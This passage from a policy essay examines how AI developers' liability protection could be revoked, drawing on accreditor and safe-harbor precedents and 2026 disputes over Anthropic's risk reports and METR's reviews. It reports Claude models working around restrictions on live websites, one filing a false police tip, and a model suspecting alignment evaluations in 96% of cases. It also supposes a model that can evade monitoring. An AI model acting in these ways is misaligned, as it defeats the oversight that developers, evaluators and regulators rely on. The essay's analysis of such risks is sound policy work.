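The Boeing and Stolt-Nielsen cases each concerned promises to a single company. The closest precedent for revoking an AI certifier's license comes from higher education. American colleges can take part in federal student aid programs only if a government-recognized accreditor approves them. The Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS) had approved Corinthian Colleges and ITT Technical Institute, two for-profit chains that closed suddenly, stranding tens of thousands of students. The government stopped recognizing ACICS in 2016, when ACICS oversaw 237 colleges with about 361,000 students, according to Higher Ed Dive.

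Under Ball's rule, all those colleges would have lost their status the same day. The government instead gave them 18 months to find another accreditor. The decision against ACICS became final on December 12, 2016, so the grace period would have ended in June 2018. In March 2018 a federal judge sent the decision back to the Education Department, which had to consider new evidence. Betsy DeVos, by then the education secretary, reinstated ACICS later that year.

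The department's staff again recommended ending recognition in January 2021. An advisory committee agreed in March, and a senior official agreed in June. ACICS appealed in July, and the deputy secretary made the final decision on August 19, 2022. The second attempt took about 19 months, and the whole process took nearly six years. The remaining colleges got another 18 months. ACICS (2022) maintained that it had substantially complied with any reasonable reading of the rules, but it did not appeal the final decision and announced in September that it would dissolve.

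If officials began acting against an AI certifier in October 2028 and moved at the pace of that second attempt, they would finish in May 2030. With the same grace period, the developers it had certified would stay protected until November 2031. A three-year certificate issued in January 2028 would have expired before then, in January 2031.

ACICS had lost most of its business long before the end, however. By August 2022 it oversaw only about two dozen colleges with some 3,800 students, by the government's count, though ACICS put the number of colleges at 44. Some of its colleges had closed, and others had presumably moved to an accreditor with better prospects. The first revocation may therefore have taken away much of ACICS's business even though the government reversed it. That fits Hadfield and Clark's point that clients need somewhere else to go, which a frontier developer might not have.

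A grace period protects a certifier's clients but puts the people the certifier was supposed to protect at risk. In 2022 the government reduced this risk by attaching conditions. Within 30 days each college had to submit a plan for students to finish their courses elsewhere if it closed. It had to warn students that they might lose their aid, and it faced limits on enrolling new students who would not finish in time. It also had to post a letter of credit, a bank's guarantee that would cover some of the taxpayers' losses.

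An AI statute could include a requirement modeled on the letter of credit. A developer whose certifier lost its license would keep its protection for, say, six months only if it posted a bond to pay anyone its models injured during that time. The developer would have time to find another certifier, and injured people would not bear the cost of the first one's failure. The ACICS decisions did not address losses students had already suffered. In the same week as the second decision, the government announced that it was cancelling nearly $4 billion in loans to former ITT students, largely at taxpayers' expense.

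### A quiet exit from a safe harbor

Aristotle International left its federal program much faster. It ran one of seven programs that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had approved under the rule on children's online privacy, which requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. The government deemed companies to be complying with the rule if they paid Aristotle a fee and submitted to its checks. This safe harbor depends on a private certifier, but it protects companies from regulators, not from lawsuits by injured people.

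The FTC approved Aristotle's program in 2012. In early 2021, the agency warned Aristotle that the company might not be monitoring its members properly. The FTC found Aristotle's response inadequate, and its staff told the company that they would recommend revoking the approval. Aristotle withdrew on June 1, before the commissioners had voted. Its program was the first to leave the approved list in the two decades since the rule took effect.

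The FTC presented Aristotle's exit as proof that it would no longer let such programs flout their obligations. Aristotle denied ever failing to enforce the rule and said it withdrew for business reasons, because it had only two clients left (MLex's *Aristotle International says it respected COPPA privacy rules* (2021)). If that is true, the threat worked against a program Aristotle had little reason to keep. The case shows that a regulator can remove a small certifier in a few months without a hearing or a lawsuit, but it is weak evidence that the FTC would have done the same to a program with hundreds of members.

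Aristotle's members could no longer receive favorable treatment, but the FTC's announcement did not mention reopening anything they had done while Aristotle vouched for them. A company that had relied on lax checks since 2012 apparently kept the benefit of those years. If revocation applies only to future conduct, an AI developer would conclude that it could break the terms and still keep its protection for the period before the revocation.

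### Nineteen days in June

The American government has acted much faster against a frontier developer when it did not have to prove that anyone had broken a promise. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released only days before. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic would need a license to export or transfer either model, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world, even its own employees.

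SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) explains that Anthropic switched the models off for everybody within hours of a restriction on foreigners because it could not easily sort its users by nationality.

The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed it and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

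The government reversed itself almost as quickly. On June 26 it let some "trusted" American organizations use Mythos 5 again, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added safeguards in the meantime. Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove (2026)).

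The June order shows that officials with broad powers and a security reason can act against a leading developer overnight and reverse themselves in less than three weeks. Together with the Defense Department's supply-chain designation in March, it makes it hard to argue that frontier developers are too important for the government to act against. But neither episode shows that officials would enforce the terms of a bargain. The stated reason for the June order was a security risk, and Anthropic got its models back by negotiating with the officials who issued it.

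Blocking a model stops a danger at once but does nothing for people already hurt. Removing a liability shield doesn't stop the danger directly, and it costs the developer money only through lawsuits, insurance and lost customers. But if the removal covers past conduct, it could let the June 2028 victims recover their losses.

The two measures also affect different people. When Anthropic switched off its models, every customer immediately lost access and had a reason to complain, and the government made its first exceptions within two weeks. If the developer in the invented case lost its shield in October 2028, its customers could keep using the product and most would not notice. The developer would complain, but far fewer people would join it, so officials should find the withdrawal easier to begin and sustain.

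Mistakes in withdrawing a shield are also easier to correct, because officials can restore it retroactively. Anthropic's customers cannot get back the 19 days they spent without the models. The June order is therefore a poor guide to the procedure for withdrawing a shield. Officials may have to act on a prediction when they believe a model is about to cause a disaster, but whether a developer hid a test in March is a question about the past, and they can usually take a few weeks to hear the developer's answer.

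### Penalties too large to use

Prosecutors gave up on convicting Boeing even though they had a signed confession. They said that the second agreement with the company brought finality and immediate benefits to the public. Another consideration was that Boeing is one of the government's main suppliers. A guilty plea could have threatened its contracts with the Defense Department and NASA, although the agencies could have waived any restriction (The Standard's *US judge approves Trump administrations decision to drop Boeing criminal case*).

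The same worry may explain why prosecutors use these agreements at all. De Franco, Small and Wahid (2019) note that more than half of the agreements since 2000 date from 2010 or later, and cite anecdotal evidence that they spread because of the cost of litigation and a fear of unintended consequences. The standard example is Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, which collapsed after its conviction in 2002. Little of the firm was left when the Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later.

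An invented example shows how dependence on a company can weaken a threat to punish it. Suppose punishing the developer for hiding the March test would prevent $500 million of harm by making other developers more honest. If the only penalty is to block its models, and each day of blocking costs hospitals, banks and other customers $100 million, the penalty does more harm than good after five days, and officials will look for a settlement. The developer can work this out in March, before it decides what to do with the test, so the threat of a long block will not deter it much.

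Now suppose the penalty is the loss of liability protection for June, and the developer owes the June victims $200 million. The developer pays the people it hurt, and the hospitals and banks keep using its model. Officials have much less reason to avoid imposing this penalty. Volkswagen paid billions over its diesel cars and went on making cars, which suggests that governments will impose even a very large penalty on an important company if it takes the form of money.

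Governments would find it hardest to revoke protection for past conduct after the worst accidents, when victims most need it revoked. If victims were owed $60 billion and the developer was worth $40 billion, ending its protection could bankrupt it. A bankrupt company can keep operating while a court reorganizes its debts, but a military command that relied on the developer's model would not want to risk an interruption.

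If victims can prove in court that a developer broke the terms, withdrawing its protection does not depend on officials who might be reluctant to act. The legislature could still restore that protection, however. Eleven days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress retroactively limited the airlines' liability to the amount of their insurance because it feared that they would fail. It also created a public fund for the victims. A developer that hospitals and the armed forces could not do without might expect similar help, regardless of what its certificate said about concealment.

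A drafter cannot stop a future Congress from doing this, but can make it less likely. The statute could require each certified developer to carry enough insurance to pay a large judgment, and require government customers to keep a second supplier ready. It could also set a fixed, mandatory penalty for any developer caught hiding a risk, large enough to hurt the developer without bankrupting it. Graduated penalties would help for the same reason.

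### What a few cases can prove

These cases are well known because something went wrong or because the government was doing something for the first time, so they are not a random sample. A company that kept its promises for fear of losing its deal produces no court file, so successful deterrence is very hard to observe.

The cases also differ from an AI shield in what was at stake. Boeing and Stolt-Nielsen feared prosecution, which only the government can begin, whereas an AI shield blocks lawsuits, which injured people can start without anyone's permission. ACICS and Aristotle were certifiers, and neither case tested whether the government would pursue the companies they had approved. No victims in these cases regained a right to sue that a promise had taken away. The cases are better evidence about delay, and about what officials do when enforcement would hurt bystanders, than about the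 odds that a particular developer would lose its protection.

| Case | What the government withdrew | How long it took | Protection for past conduct | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | A January 2021 promise to drop a fraud charge | 40 months to the finding of breach in May 2024; 25 more until the appeals court's ruling took effect | Lost through the breach, then largely regained under a new agreement in May 2025 | Charge dismissed in November 2025; Boeing pays but has no conviction |
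| Ericsson | A 2019 promise to drop bribery charges | About two years to the first finding of breach in 2021; a plea in March 2023 | Lost | Guilty plea and a further penalty |
| Stolt-Nielsen | A January 2003 promise not to prosecute | Suspended within three months; formally revoked in March 2004 | The government treated it as void; a court enforced it in November 2007 | Indictment dismissed, no appeal; new leniency terms in 2008 |
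| ACICS | Recognition as a college accreditor | Ended in December 2016, restored in 2018, ended again in August 2022 | Not at issue; colleges kept access to federal aid for 18 more months | ACICS dissolved |
| Aristotle | Approval, since 2012, to run a children's privacy safe harbor | A few months from the warning to its exit on June 1, 2021 | No announced effect on members' earlier conduct | Aristotle left before any vote to revoke |
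| June 2026 order | Anthropic's freedom to offer two models to foreigners without a license | Immediate; lifted after 18 days | Not at issue | Access restored on July 1, 2026 |

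## Whether a concealed risk would be found

Officials who want to revoke protection, and victims who want to challenge it, first have to learn what the developer knew. In the hypothetical case, the March 2028 test becomes known in October, and the earlier calculation assumed a 20% chance of discovery. Events in 2026 give some idea of how outsiders learn about a developer's internal systems and how often the developer itself misunderstands them.

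### Four ways an answer can be wrong

Suppose the certifier asks in April 2028 whether any of the developer's models can evade monitoring, and concludes from the answer that none can.

| Situation | What happened | What the files would show | Should the developer lose protection for past injuries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate lie | Executives have read the March result and answer no | The test report, and proof that they read it | Yes |
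| Omission | The developer describes its monitoring accurately and does not mention the March test | The test report, and no sign that anyone sent it | Yes, if it knew of the result and had a duty to report it |
| Honest misjudgment | The safety team blames a faulty test and answers no | The test report and the team's reasoning | Only for injuries the danger caused, and only if it kept the result from the certifier |
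| Unseen risk | No test has revealed the problem | Nothing | No, unless it avoided looking |

A clawback has to cover omissions as well as lies, because otherwise a developer could avoid it by leaving a risk out of its report. It should not cover a risk the developer could not have detected. The threat of losing protection cannot make a developer report something it doesn't know, and an insurer could not estimate the chance of a clawback over an undetectable risk. The clawback should still apply to a developer that cancels a test because the early results look bad, since that developer chose not to learn about the risk.

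Honest misjudgment is the hardest case. If the developer gives the certifier the March data along with its mistaken reading, the certifier can correct the mistake, and the developer should keep its protection. If the developer keeps the data to itself because it thinks the result is unimportant, the certifier can't correct the mistake, so the developer should compensate the people injured by that danger.

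In practice, the four situations overlap. A team that dismisses the result in March and sees the same behavior twice in May has moved from misjudgment to omission, perhaps without anyone deciding to hide anything. Knowledge is also spread across a company. An engineer may understand the result, a manager may reduce it to one line, and an executive may then sign a false statement that they believe. No developer can report everything, so any summary will leave out details that a plaintiff could later call crucial.

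### A factor of two

A dispute over Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how fine these distinctions can get. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress that AI is speeding up. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects its models to be improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. AI also has to be a plausible cause of the increase.

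The public version of the August report said that AI had greatly sped up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", a doubt that its public wording did not convey. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

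METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low. It also concluded that those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold.

METR published a broader assessment the same day, based on internal data and about 15 interviews. Most of the team thought that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the benchmark estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models.

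With a range that wide, 1.97 is effectively the same result as 2, so it is hard to call the August statement false. The better criticism is that Anthropic left out its uncertainty when a small change in the estimate would have put it over the threshold. But Anthropic gave METR the private version, which a company trying to deceive its assessor would be unlikely to do. METR's finding that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold does not establish that the company lied or broke any law.

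Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. In a securities filing in early November, the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold because of the progress it expected from future models, not because of what it had observed in current ones. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

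If a threshold depends on what a developer expects, the developer has some choice over when to announce that it has crossed it. An AI certificate that used such a threshold should require the developer to report its estimate and the range around it, as well as whether it thinks it has crossed the threshold.

Much of the evidence behind the dispute is still secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and describe where the redactions mattered, but Brinsa reports that it acknowledged readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's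 work harder to check. In a liability dispute, an assessor in METR's position might know enough to justify withdrawing a certificate, while the June victims could not find out why.

METR had found a plainer mistake in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no when it summarized a staff survey about the use of its models. METR (2026) considered the report's evidence inadequate, partly because the survey was so small, but agreed on other grounds that the risk was very low. Under a statute that ended protection over any false statement, the miscount would have been a breach, so the statement also has to be material, under whichever of the earlier legal definitions the drafter chooses.

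### Risks the developer did not see

Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, those filters did not run on contractors' chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company had not noticed, and it revised an earlier risk rating once it disclosed the gap, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists.

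If a certifier had asked in January 2026 whether the filters covered every conversation, Anthropic could have said yes in good faith and been wrong. Once it knew about the gap, not telling its certifier would have been an omission. If it noticed the gap in April, when the gap ended, about four months passed before it told the public on August 14. A certificate would need to require disclosure much sooner, probably within days.

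In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic disclosed on October 9, 2026 that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. In July, one model had submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The police had treated the tip as spam, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

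Those two months include both the time before Anthropic knew about the tip and the time it then took to tell the police. A rule against concealment should count only the time after the developer knew. If a drafter also wants developers to detect such actions quickly, the certificate should set a separate monitoring standard, such as a deadline for reviewing the logs of any model with internet access. A developer that missed that standard would break a term without concealing anything.

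Some risks may stay hidden even from a developer that looks carefully. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than it would with real users, although the suspicion alone does not prove that it does.

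This limits what a developer can honestly certify. It can state that it ran specified tests, that the model behaved safely in them, and that the model often showed signs of test awareness. It has much weaker grounds for saying the model will behave safely in a hospital. A drafter should therefore require developers to certify their tests and results, which someone can check later, and to report any signs of test awareness. A developer required to certify that its model is safe could lose its protection for being wrong about something nobody yet knows how to measure.

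### Outside evaluators

Anthropic supplied most of the evidence in these episodes. They show that a developer willing to disclose can still make serious mistakes, but they reveal little about how likely a developer is to be caught if it wants to hide something. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gave the company credit for volunteering alarming information, presuming that it was not silently leaving out the worst. When METR piloted these reviews in 2025, it conceded that its practices would not work against a developer trying to game them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied on redacted and unredacted drafts that Anthropic had shared.

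Evaluators have since gained more access, although the developers still control part of what they publish.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators could see | The developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report, published October 2026 | The internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it |
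| METR's assessment of research acceleration, November 2026 | Internal data and interviews with staff | Anthropic could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had done so |
| Six METR staff at Anthropic, announced October 15, 2026 | Access like that of an employee | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Whatever falls within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

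A right to veto is dangerous even if the developer never uses it, because readers cannot tell how many reviews were never published. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic made no redactions and that its feedback did not change the reviewers' conclusions.

An embedded evaluator has a better chance of learning about the March test than a certifier that visits once a year, because someone who can read internal discussions may come across a result without knowing to ask for it. If the evaluator's access is narrower, the developer can keep the test hidden from the evaluator. During the acceleration assessment, Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back may also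 hesitate to accuse the developer.

Finding the test would not help the June victims unless the evaluator could tell someone with power over the certificate. A developer can reasonably ask to keep its research methods out of a public report, but that does not justify withholding a safety finding from the body that licenses its certifier. The statute could require evaluators to send that body an unredacted copy of the report, much as the FRONTIER Act's supplemental reports would go to the government, and void any contract term that forbids this.

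### Incident reports, employees and lawsuits

Incident reports work best when a failure leaves traces outside the company. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The March test would probably not count as a critical safety incident, because SB 53 has the same exception as the FRONTIER Act for deception in evaluations. The false police tip would probably not count either, because it didn't kill or injure anyone. The developer also writes the report, so incident reports expose concealment only if someone else already has evidence that a report is false or missing.

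Employees may know about a risk that the developer concealed. SB 53 protects employees responsible for critical-safety risks who report a substantial catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Developers may not stop them from reporting to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, or punish them for doing so. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer outside the safety staff would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 does not cover reports to a private certifier, so anyone drafting a certification scheme should add that protection.

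The chance that someone speaks up depends heavily on how many people know. Suppose each person who has seen the March result has a 2% chance (an invented figure) of telling an outsider, whatever the others do. If five people know, the chance that at least one talks is 1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup>, or about 10%. With 11 people it is about 20%, the figure used in the earlier calculation. With 17 it is about 29%, which in that calculation is just enough to make disclosure cheaper than concealment even if the developer risked only its future protection. Colleagues influence one another, so the real probabilities would differ from these, but the developer clearly gains by keeping a bad result within a small group. A certifier could counter this by requiring developers to circulate serious findings to a named list of staff, including some who do not report to the executives in charge of the product.

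Lawsuits are the most forceful way to obtain documents. The victims' lawyers can demand test reports and internal messages, and can question employees under oath. A judge can order the developer to produce material that it redacted from a public report, usually on condition that the lawyers keep it confidential. METR's assessment includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which lawyers could use to decide what to request. Congress can also compel a developer to hand over documents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the assessment at all, but endorses a call for Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full version.

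Lawsuits can expose a concealed risk only after someone has been hurt, and the developer may win by producing its certificate before the victims see its test results. A statute could let victims demand documents before the judge rules on the liability protection, but only about what the developer knew of the danger and what it told its certifier. Confidentiality orders and secret settlements can also keep what the documents show from later victims, so the court should send any evidence of concealment to the licensing body.

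Even then, the documents might not emerge until 2031. If revocation affects only future events, a discovery that late brings the developer no penalty, because its three-year certificate will have expired that January. If revocation also covers past injuries, the developer would still be exposed to any claim pending in court. Covering past injuries therefore increases the penalty and gives people more time to find what the developer hid.

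### California's rule against false statements

SB 53 also comes closer than any other existing rule to banning misreporting by AI developers. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its own published safety framework. Both prohibitions exempt a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

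The exception covers a statement only if it was both honest and reasonable, so it does not protect a lie. It protects an honest misjudgment only if a sensible company could have made it, and it will usually protect a statement about a risk the developer could not see. Omission is harder to judge, because a developer that never mentions the March test has made no statement about it. However, SB 53 separately requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. A summary that described the developer's monitoring as effective but left out the March test could be misleading.

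Anyone who tried to apply the rule to Anthropic's August report would face the same difficulty as METR's readers. Anthropic could answer that its central estimate was below two. A critic could reply that the company also thought the true figure could plausibly be higher, and that a reasonable company would have told the public. No regulator or court appears to have found that the statement broke the law.

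In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent allegation under SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that the company's own framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously over long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. A developer that writes its own promises can later choose the reading that suits it, so the certifier has good reason to settle the wording before issuing a certificate.

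No enforcement case over a false statement appears to be public. Only the attorney general can bring one, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. In the earlier calculation, disclosure cost the developer $300 million. With a 20% chance of discovery, a single violation would add at most $200,000 to the expected cost of hiding the test. Even if discovery were certain, the state would need to prove at least 300 violations for the penalties to match the cost of disclosure.
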